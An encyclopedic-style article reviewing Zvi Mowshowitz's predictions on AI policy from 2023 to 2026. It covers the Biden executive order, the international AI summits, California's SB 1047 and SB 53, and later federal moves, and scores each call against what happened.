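# Zvi Mowshowitz's predictions on AI policy, 2023 to 2026, and how they turned out

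## Who Mowshowitz is and how his policy calls can be scored

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, has covered artificial intelligence and its politics since 2023. He previously played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007, placed bets and priced betting markets for a living, and wrote weekly posts on Covid through the pandemic. He has commented, often within days, on President Biden's executive order on AI, the international AI summits, California's bill SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the attempts in Washington to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Many of those posts contain predictions, and most of the outcomes are now known.

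Mowshowitz calls himself a journalist on his newsletter's about page. He usually publishes five posts a week. He warns that working quickly makes his posts less accurate and that he often corrects them after publication, so the web version can differ from the emailed one. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Dean Ball estimated that Mowshowitz writes well over 10,000 words a week and called him "consistently thoughtful and probing". Ball is a policy writer who has argued with Mowshowitz in public and who worked at OpenAI by August 2026.

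He also reads the documents he writes about. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill to set up a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, and Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. His main worry was that officials would have too much discretion. Permit applicants would earn points for things like reputation, so the agency could reject a company that had followed every rule, and he named Elon Musk as someone an administration might shut out. He said that he had skipped what he took for boilerplate, relied on Google's Gemini model for the sections on rulemaking, and didn't know enough about legislative drafting to spot an unusual clause. Although he is a layman, other people rely on his close readings. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, was at first sceptical of SB 1047. In *Asterisk/Zvi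 on California's AI Bill*, he reported Mowshowitz's conclusion that the bill was pretty good and had been misrepresented, and he sent readers to the magazine version, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*.

### His outlook

Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone. His welcome post for new subscribers, *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023), says that unless people solve a set of impossibly hard problems at the first attempt, we all die. He also dislikes most regulation. He runs a small nonprofit, Balsa Research, whose first goal is to repeal the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. His most-read post argues that car-seat rules for children reduce births enough to justify repealing them for that reason alone.

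On most subjects, including Covid, Mowshowitz thinks strong coordination by governments is either impossible or worse than the problem it is meant to solve. He makes an exception for AI in his weekly post *AI #27*, from the late summer of 2023, because this problem "kills everyone". But in an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he opposed any law that dictates how companies train their models, arguing that governments understand the techniques poorly and cannot undo a bad requirement quickly. He would rather make developers strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and give the companies an antitrust waiver so that they can make safety agreements.

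Both leanings can bias a forecast. Someone who expects catastrophe may treat one lost bill as a final defeat, and someone who distrusts agencies will tend to predict that a law will work badly, whatever its text says. Mowshowitz also wants some of these measures to pass and others to fail, so when he warns that a bad bill is about to pass, he may be trying to rouse its opponents. He avoids heavily political topics where he can, because he thinks they produce more argument than insight. That is reasonable for a newsletter, but it leaves a gap in his coverage, since elections and party deals decide much of what happens to AI law.

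### The policy terms

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Biden signed the one on AI on 30 October 2023, and among much else it obliged large AI developers to share their safety tests with the government, as Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) explain in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*

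A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a model. The order's initial figure was 10^26 operations, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order*. These thresholds are meant to cover frontier models, the most capable of their time, which only a handful of developers can afford to make.

Model-based regulation places duties on the developer of a large model, whatever people use the model for. Use-based regulation sets duties for particular applications, such as hiring or lending. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used this distinction when he vetoed SB 1047. The forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

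Preemption is federal law or action that overrides state law on the same subject. Definitions vary. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts even a law that only penalises states for regulating AI. The moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years (later cut to five), was an attempt at preemption.

### How he forecasts

Mowshowitz likes prediction markets, where users trade on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. His favourite is Manifold, where any user can open a market and most markets use play money. He opens some himself, including *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, and his weekly posts constantly quote market prices.

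A market probability that Mowshowitz quotes counts as his own forecast only if he says he agrees with it. *AI #27* reports that Manifold gave an 82% chance that Google would release Gemini, the model it was then preparing, before the end of 2023, and a similar chance that Gemini would beat OpenAI's GPT-4 when it came out. Mowshowitz adds: "I indeed expect this to happen on both counts." This commits him to thinking both outcomes likely, but not to a specific probability. In the same post he passes on a rumour that OpenAI could release GPT-5 as early as that December, and notes that the market "seems skeptical at 13%". He says how badly he would think of OpenAI if the rumour came true, but not whether 13% is too high or too low, so he gives no forecast to score.

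Mowshowitz mostly states his policy predictions in words and rarely gives numbers of his own. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) responded to the governor's decision with "It's over", but the same sentence allows for a comeback at some unspecified time. He did give a number in the August 2026 interview, where he put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months at roughly 5%.

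He can forecast in numbers when he chooses to. In 2021 he went through a list of Alexander's forecasts and said whether he would buy or sell each one at Alexander's probability, and at what probability he would stop. He later reviewed the results in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*. A LessWrong post, *Scott Alexander 2021 Predictions*, compared both men with market prices on 19 of the questions and found Mowshowitz about as good as the market and better than Alexander. That is a respectable result, but on four of the 19 his number was identical to the market's, which explains part of the tie. Also, none of the questions was about AI law, where there are fewer good markets to learn from.

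In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz complained that critics of AI bills raise false alarms. He asked for people who would attach probabilities to their objections, with extra credit for also estimating the chance that the bill passes. His own posts on bills seldom meet that standard.

### Calls, assessments and scores

A call is a dated public statement by Mowshowitz about what will happen, specific enough to compare with events, such as his expectation about Gemini. *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about whether the bill will include the moratorium, shows how specific a forecast can be. It names the body, the act and the deadline. Mowshowitz's sentences rarely contain all three, so the rest has to be inferred from context. Where he gives no deadline, the natural one is the end of the process he was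 writing about, such as a legislative session.

An assessment is Mowshowitz's judgement of whether a law or event is good or bad. For example, in *On the Executive Order* he described the order's compute thresholds as "highly reasonable". Later events may make that view look wiser or more foolish, but it cannot be scored because it is not a prediction.

A conditional call is a forecast of what follows if something else happens first. In the 2026 interview, Mowshowitz said that if a government banned a particular training technique, whatever developers used to get around the ban would probably be worse. Nobody can test that forecast until a government passes such a ban.

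Each call gets one of five scores.

| Score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Right | What he said would happen did happen, within the time he gave or the context implied. |
| Partly right | One part of the call held and another failed, for instance the outcome but not the date. |
| Wrong | Events have settled the matter, and what he said would happen did not. |
| Void | The call was conditional, and its condition can no longer come about. |
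| Open | Events had not settled the matter by December 2026, or the condition could still come about. |

The Gemini prediction was partly right. Google released Gemini in December 2023, but it held back the largest version until the following February, and the version it released first was clearly weaker than GPT-4. The 5% forecast about a biological incident remains open until August 2027, and scoring it will still require deciding what "serious" meant. A forecast of how a bill would affect the industry is void if the bill doesn't become law.

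Statements that use "likely" or "I expect" count as predictions that something will happen, but those that use "might" don't, because no later event could prove them false. For example, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* suggests that supporters might be able to come back with a better version of the bill, which is not scored as a prediction.

These labels are harsh on a careful forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "likely" to mean 70% will still be wrong three times in ten. Mowshowitz has himself argued that it is a mistake to call a sensible 75% forecast wrong merely because the event didn't happen, and he has a point. In the table, "wrong" means only that events went against his forecast. Whether he should have known better depends on the evidence he had at the time.

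The Brier score is a better way to score forecasts that give probabilities. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a beginner's guide from the University of Virginia Library, defines it as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Manifold gave an 82% chance that Gemini would be released in 2023, and it was, so that forecast scores (1 − 0.82)² = 0.0324. A perfect score is 0, and a guess of 50% always scores 0.25.

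That score belongs to Manifold's traders, though. Mowshowitz gave no probability, as with nearly all of his policy calls, and the score can't be calculated without one. A scorer could decide that "likely" means 70%, but the result would then depend as much on that number as on his judgement. Other pundits also leave out probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how researchers, above all Philip Tetlock, worked out how to keep a forecaster's record with explicit probabilities, and how pundits went on without them.

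### Hindsight and selection

A sentence written after an event can read like a forecast. The welcome post first appeared in December 2023, and its current text says that the summits and the executive order "essentially failed". A reader going by the original date would take this for a prediction, but Mowshowitz added the remark when he revised the post in 2026, after the failures. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) contains a less obvious case. It says most people had not expected the moratorium to survive the Byrd rule (which limits provisions unrelated to the budget in budget reconciliation bills), but the moratorium was already out of the bill when Mowshowitz wrote this. He was also describing other people's expectations, and he concedes in the next sentence that for a while the moratorium looked as if it might pass.

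Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read genuine forecasts. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, describes hindsight bias as being more confident that evidence supports a hypothesis once one knows the hypothesis is true. A juror who has learned that a train derailed, for example, will rate the track as more dangerous than she would have before. Hedden disputes the common view that this is a fallacy. Either way, it complicates scoring, because a vague complaint from 2023 can look like a precise warning to a reader who knows what happened in 2025. The safest course is to use only what Mowshowitz published before the event and to judge it by its plain meaning.

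The other problem is selection bias. Five posts a week for nearly four years contain far more predictions than anyone will collect, and people remember the striking ones. Admirers quote his successes and opponents quote his worst mistakes, so both leave out the dull predictions that came true, such as that a committee would weaken a bill or a deadline would slip. Going subject by subject through the posts that preceded each decision helps, provided the dull predictions are included. The result still can't be read as a success rate, because ten remarks about the fate of one bill are closer to one test than to ten when a single signature or veto settles them all.

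## The Biden executive order and the international summits, from 2023 to their reversal in 2025

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Mowshowitz read all of its almost 20,000 words and found that it mostly told federal agencies to write reports. It required little of private companies. A developer whose model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations had to notify the government and describe its safety precautions and test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report their location and computing power. Such a centre, running at full capacity, would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

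None of this restricted what anyone could build. Mowshowitz read the rule as letting developers do whatever they liked as long as they told the government what they had and hadn't done.

Mowshowitz called the order "the prelude to potential government action in the future" and listed requirements that could follow from the reports it called for: safety measures for training and releasing large models, limits on foreign access to computing power or advanced models, watermarks on AI output, privacy technology, protections against discrimination, and perhaps some protection for jobs. He also warned people who wanted more regulation that the order might be mistaken for real action and take the place of stronger measures.

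Mowshowitz presented the list only as what might follow if policy went in the direction the reports pointed, so its items are not predictions. His word "prelude" does imply slightly more, that the government would later do something with the reports.

He thought the drafters had made one bad mistake, the definition of AI, which they took from an existing statute. It covers systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", so he pointed out that it might exclude an AI that set its own goals and include an automatic toilet flusher. He asked GPT-4 for a better definition and thought he got one. Soon afterwards he wrote that he presumed someone would fix the problem, but nobody did. The mistake probably mattered less than he feared, because the reporting duty depended on the compute figures and on a separate definition of "dual-use foundation model", most of which he liked.

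### Objections from both sides

For people who wanted to pause AI development, a reporting requirement was a weak measure. The 10^26 threshold was high compared with others then under discussion, and probably no existing model had reached it. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, estimated that reaching the data-centre threshold would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and no company had publicly announced a cluster of that size. Mowshowitz acknowledged a real risk that the threshold was too high, but he defended it because he thought a lower one would have looked unreasonable and met more resistance.

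The louder complaint was that the order overreached. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued for regulating uses of AI instead. Critics warned that as computers get cheaper, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover small ones later, and that governments tend to add to reporting duties once they exist. Mowshowitz usually has a lot of sympathy for this kind of argument, and complained that its supporters put so little effort into the many industries where regulation has already expanded this way. He thought the argument failed for AI because once people can download a sufficiently dangerous model, some will misuse it, and policing every use would take far more surveillance than tracking a few enormous training runs. He admitted that the reporting duty could grow into a real burden, but he did not expect it to.

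He was right, but he deserves little credit because the duty lasted less than fifteen months. Ng's worry about small companies was never tested either. xAI's Grok 3, probably the first publicly released model above 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, four weeks after the duty ended.

### What became of the order

The Commerce Department proposed two rules but had finalised neither when Biden left office. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who were training powerful models. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and data-centre owners above roughly the order's thresholds. Meanwhile, the government collected the information directly under the order, and the reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models was still in force on the day Trump returned to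 office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The department went furthest on foreign access. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, it issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups, capped the number of advanced chips most of them could buy, and extended export controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule is the closest match to anything on Mowshowitz's list. But it was based on export-control law and extended chip restrictions that began with China in 2022, so Biden's officials might well have written it without the order.

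The other items had less effect. Agencies published guidance on watermarking, privacy technology and the treatment of workers, but none of it bound AI companies. The health department banned discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients, but it had proposed that rule in 2022, before the order.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, as PYMNTS's *Trump Repeals Biden's Executive Order on AI Development and Use* recounts. The revocation immediately stopped work on the safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days later Trump signed another order directing agencies to undo policies they had adopted to comply with Biden's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign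 group, condemned the new order as irresponsible and argued that nobody had shown that basic reporting duties hold back AI (EPIC, 2025). The Commerce Department kept one product of the Biden order, the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models with companies' consent, but removed the word "safety" from its name.

Mowshowitz's prediction that the executive order was a prelude to further government action was partly right. The government made two proposals and issued an export rule, but the proposals stalled and the next administration scrapped the rule before it took effect.

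On 1 October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mowshowitz wrote that if Trump kept his promise to repeal the executive order, even minimal transparency would depend on voluntary commitments by the leading labs. He added that Meta and "other bad actors" were unlikely to make and honour such commitments.

The condition was met less than four months later, and Mowshowitz's forecast was correct. For the rest of 2025, no American law required developers to tell the government about a frontier training run or publish their safety tests. That changed when California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but he was writing about American rules. His remark about Meta held up less well, since the company published a safety framework in February 2025. Mowshowitz thought Meta had written it with obvious contempt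 for the whole exercise, and it is not yet clear whether the company will honour it under pressure.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended, which pleased Mowshowitz, who had complained that the order's list of foreign partners left China out, apparently because nobody in Washington had contacted Beijing. In *On the UK Summit* he judged the event highly positive on balance. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could do serious, even catastrophic harm. The leading companies, including Meta, published safety policies and agreed to let governments test new models. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would chair an international report on the science.

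He also complained that the declaration doesn't mention extinction, and that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who had spoken plainly about that risk before, avoided it in his closing speech. Others were harsher. Elon Musk posted a sigh, and a group of trade unions and critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the summit a lost opportunity dominated by big technology companies.

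Mowshowitz declared the Bletchley summit a success because two more were promised, in South Korea and France. That assessment looks worse in hindsight, because the project collapsed at the French summit. He made no forecast either way, writing that in five years people might see Bletchley as a watershed or as nothing important, and that neither would surprise him. He did predict that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would be everywhere if AI kept improving, and he called it a serious oversight that the delegates had barely discussed them. He was right about agents, which were in wide use by 2026.

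The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept up the momentum. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety frameworks before the meeting in France.

The French government named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The final statement covered jobs, market concentration and linguistic diversity, and dropped the earlier concern with catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. J.D. Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

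Mowshowitz responded furiously in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, calling the statement "actively worse than nothing" and the American position madness. He blamed France for using the event to raise money and promote Mistral, a French AI company with close links to the government. He wrote that the American delegation had demanded the removal of the passages on risk, then declined to sign because of the remaining language on inclusion. These claims are assessments or reporting rather than predictions.

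David Sacks, who ran AI policy in the White House, thought Vance's speech was brilliant. Vance had argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules mainly benefit the incumbent. The suspicion is reasonable, since established firms often profit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had in fact all fought the relevant bills. Outsiders can check this against the companies' public positions, but his further claim that the companies were even more hostile in private rests on his own contacts.

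### The Paris forecasts

Mowshowitz writes that in an earlier version of the post he tried to say that one bad statement didn't mean the end of the summits and that things could still turn around. He took this back because he no longer believed it. In the published version, he describes the dream of coordination through summits as apparently dead. But he also says that he does not think all future international cooperation is dead, and that governments could change course, "potentially in quite a hurry".

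The two passages are about different things, though an unfriendly reader could say that he covered himself both ways. One is about the series of meetings that began at Bletchley. The other is about anything governments might ever agree on, and it isn't a prediction because it says only what could happen.

He was right about the summits themselves. The next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew delegates from more than 100 countries, with over 20 heads of state and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by IAPS, a think tank. The organisers wanted to turn the conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. After the Paris summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the risks of AI to be at the top of the next agenda, but they weren't. Amber Sinha had written after Paris that the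 summits were deliberately moving from safety towards innovation. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026), Sinha judged that the Delhi summit had taken this shift to its logical conclusion.

The UN secretary-general told the Delhi meeting that a UN panel on AI would work towards "science-led governance". The American delegation warned against centralised control (Forster, 2026). A scientific panel could one day support an agreement, but it puts no limits on any developer.

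Mowshowitz also correctly predicted that the summits' concrete legacy would be safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will test for and handle severe risks. By the time of the Paris meeting every major Western lab had one, though xAI's was marked "DRAFT" on each page and Amazon's was vague about everything except security. Microsoft's framework applies to models above 10^26 operations, the threshold used in the now-revoked Biden order. Some states, beginning with California, have since made publication a legal requirement, which gives the frameworks a firmer basis than any summit did. Mowshowitz went too far when he added that frameworks and other voluntary commitments were all that was left, because the British institute and Bengio's report also survived.

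### Washington changes its mind

The Paris summit convinced Mowshowitz that the people who had wanted to pass regulation quickly, before political conditions turned against it, had been right. He wrote that the window "may already be closed", especially at the federal level. The word "may" makes this too tentative to count as a prediction. A firmer claim would have been wrong about the White House but right about Congress.

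On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats it as a reversal, which it was compared with Vance's speech. The order mainly concerned cybersecurity, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. It was voluntary and gave officials no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Companies could therefore refuse to provide the access to models that Trump's order requested, whereas Biden's order had required them to report but had not asked for access. Officials finished the details later that summer, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration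 finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Congress moved more slowly. In mid-September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, amid what Solender (2026) called a panic over AI in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought there was almost no chance left of passing a law before the midterm elections. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the floor.

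By early December the White House was doing much more than it had in June. The SI Force, a White House body, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model before release, which they say would in effect put the administration's existing practice into law. The administration had begun by abolishing a reporting requirement, and less than two years later it was close to deciding which models could be released. None of the three bills had become law.

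In the Paris post, Mowshowitz also predicted that federal action, if it came at all, would "probably be in the wake of some new crisis" and would probably be neither wise nor well informed. Federal action did come, because requiring audits and reviewing models before release counts even without a new statute. It is less clear whether there was a crisis. The June order addressed the danger from models that can help hackers, which looks more like a response to a threat than to a disaster. The stricter measures came after the September panic, which fits his prediction better. It is fair to call him partly right about the timing. Whether the response was wise is a matter of judgment.

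One of his readers had expected the mood to change for a different reason. In a comment under the Paris post, the reader argued that climate campaigners can point to hurricanes, while people worried about AI can offer only scenarios that sound like science fiction. The reader thought politicians would take notice once AI had wiped out whole professions and angry voters had lost their jobs. Politicians did take notice, but the June order dealt with hacking, not employment. Mowshowitz's own prediction was less specific. He wrote that as AI became more capable, people would have to confront the situation "on various levels". He was right. The prediction was vague enough that it was unlikely to be wrong, but he made it in the week of Vance's speech, when the White House was heading the other way.

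## California's SB 1047, the veto, and the laws that came instead

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have gone well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. In its final form, SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy of it, and pay for an outside audit every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

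The main duty was to take reasonable care that the model didn't cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and AI acting on its own, at least $500 million in damage. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

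Mowshowitz thought of SB 1047 as a transparency bill. He argued in his August 2024 *Guide to SB 1047* that ordinary negligence law already made a careless developer liable, so the main change would be that outsiders could read the safety plan and object before anything went wrong. He called it by far the best light-touch bill "we are ever going to get".

### Would Newsom sign?

Mowshowitz wrote about the bill within days of its introduction, judging it a good-faith effort with some loopholes and some overreach, and opened his Manifold market on whether it would become law. A weakened version would still count if it became law, unless amendments left it doing essentially nothing. In May he answered objections to the bill and noted that, according to Manifold, it still had a substantial chance, but he did not say whether he agreed.

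In August legislators softened the bill, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a looser duty to take reasonable care. In *AI #78*, that week's newsletter, Mowshowitz wrote that the changes made the bill more likely to pass and that the outcome would depend on Newsom. He thought the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it, and that the legislature would not override a veto. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 to 1, and the Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, according to *In Support of SB 1047* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Despite those margins, the legislature did not override Newsom's veto, as Mowshowitz had predicted.

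It was also a fairly safe prediction, since California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Newsom's decision was harder to predict. Mowshowitz wrote, "For now, he's not telling," and neither the guide nor *AI #78* gives a probability for what he would do.

Other people did give probabilities. The forum post *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* pointed out that governors veto only about 15% of the bills that reach them and asked why this one should be so different. It suggested, among other reasons, that Newsom had national ambitions and needed to please the party establishment or the big technology companies. On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and the bill's odds on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, fell from 46% to 20%. The next day Meyer (2024), in *California Gov.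 Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws*, still described him as undecided.

By about 20 September, traders on the Manifold question *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, a 17% chance that he would sign the bill, and a 6% chance that he would let the deadline pass, which would make it law without his signature. Together, the last two gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law. Mowshowitz's own market stood at 26%.

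Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and the market resolved to NO. A forecaster who gave the bill an 85% chance from the base rate alone would have a Brier score of 0.72. The Polymarket price before the governor's "chilling effect" speech scores 0.21 and Mowshowitz's market on 20 September scores 0.07, so traders evidently learned something from the speech. Ball, who opposed the bill, said afterwards that the veto had been obvious since the speech and that the markets were slow. Mowshowitz replied that in that case people had passed up an easy profit. That is a fair answer, but one veto can't show whether 20% was too high.

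### Forecasts that nobody can test

The veto voided most of the predictions about SB 1047, including some of Mowshowitz's most specific ones. He expected the annual audit to cost little. A thinly traded Manifold market gave an 81% chance that one would be available for under $500,000, and Mowshowitz, who rarely committed to a probability range, wrote that the true chance was higher still. He offered to bet against anyone who thought startups would leave California. He also expected the bill to slow frontier development slightly at first, but thought better safety practices might more than make up for it.

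The predictions of harm can't be tested either, because the bill never became law. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, said it would do more harm than good. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expected it to hurt open-source developers by making them liable for what others did with their models. Ball had called the first version an effort to strangle AI.

One prediction in the guide could still be tested after the veto because it was about computing prices. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that by 1 January 2027 a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and he presumed that one of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. He was explaining why officials couldn't use the compute threshold to bring small companies under the law. At those prices, the dollar limits, which officials had no power to lower, would determine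 which models the law covered.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so the run costs less than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs under $1.44. The second figure requires an hourly price below 48 cents. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which puts the first prediction close to the threshold, but the second still looks too optimistic. Both remain open until the end of the year.

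### What share prices can show

Mowshowitz proposed a test of the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the AI industry. If investors believed the claim, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen when the bill's chances fell. They did not move noticeably on 17 September, when the bill's chance of becoming law fell by 26 percentage points, or on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that Nvidia's performance in particular was "incompatible" with the bill having a substantial effect on AI companies in general. He had already doubted in August that the bill would hurt Nvidia's share price.

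The test is a good one for the most extreme claims. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a fall of 26 points in its chances of becoming law should have raised the shares by nearly 8%, which would have been easy to notice. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 4%, the expected rise is only about 1%, and Nvidia's shares often moved by more than that in a day for no clear reason. Mowshowitz mentions that a possible interruption to the supply of quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, made the second date harder to interpret. The startups whose future was in dispute had no listed shares, and Nvidia could sell its chips outside California. Share prices also don't measure the bill's effect on safety.

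### The forecast after the veto

Besides his objection about high-risk uses, Newsom complained that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored the bill, highlighted this reason when it reported the veto in *AI Safety Newsletter #42*. Mowshowitz didn't believe this was Newsom's real reason. He was sure Newsom would have been even less willing to sign a broader bill, and wrote that he would be "rather shocked" to learn otherwise.

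He did take the objection about uses seriously, and based his main forecast on it. Mowshowitz thought Newsom clearly wanted California to lead on AI, so he would sign other bills, with more impact than those he had signed in 2024. Those bills would probably regulate uses. Once lawmakers started doing that, they would end up with something like the EU's AI Act, with a growing list of things that anyone deploying AI must or must not let it do, often with no allowance for reasonable care. Small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 exempted, would suffer most. He wrote that the people who had helped to kill the bill and now called for use-based rules "are going to regret that".

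Mowshowitz called this outcome "reasonably likely", but he hedged. He said Newsom might change his mind if the politics changed, if a much stronger model appeared, or if his advisers saw what the alternative looked like, and that "in theory" supporters might return with a better model-based bill.

Some of the bill's opponents shared the fear. Mowshowitz said that Ball was even more apprehensive about use-based regulation than he was himself. Ball cited an order by Newsom requiring companies that bid for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. But Ball drew a different lesson, that people should work for better bills and be friendlier about it, and he never came to think that California should have enacted SB 1047. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, agreed with Mowshowitz that opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill, and expected the next attempt to come from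 the actors' union.

Mowshowitz had written that without rules on compute or models, the only choices left were "an EU-style regime" and doing essentially nothing. A reader on the forum LessWrong correctly objected that the EU Act has rules on models too. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attack, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The objection matters to the forecast because a law can resemble the EU Act by regulating models.

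### The bill that came back

Newsom had already signed 18 AI bills in 2024, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Most covered narrow subjects such as deepfakes. In the autumn of 2025 he signed four AI transparency laws in less than a month, according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. The most important was SB 53, signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Mowshowitz was right that more laws would follow and that they would matter more.

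But SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, regulates models. He discussed what he had learned from the SB 1047 fight on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Wiener left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

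In 2024 an online commentator predicted that SB 1047 would come back stronger than its opponents wanted. Mowshowitz replied that it would come back "wrong", meaning that it would target uses of AI. It came back weaker and targeted models, so neither prediction was right.

He seems to have misjudged the people advising Newsom. After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help design new rules, among them Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill, had won Newsom over and that use-based rules were coming. In its June 2025 report, the group instead recommended transparency from frontier developers, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on the report.

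The same law supports Mowshowitz's doubts about Newsom's sincerity. Newsom rejected SB 1047 for covering only the biggest models, then signed a law that also covers only the biggest models and puts most of its requirements on the richest companies. His complaint that such a limit would create a false sense of security evidently wasn't decisive. Mowshowitz would have forecast better if he had been as suspicious of the rest of the veto message.

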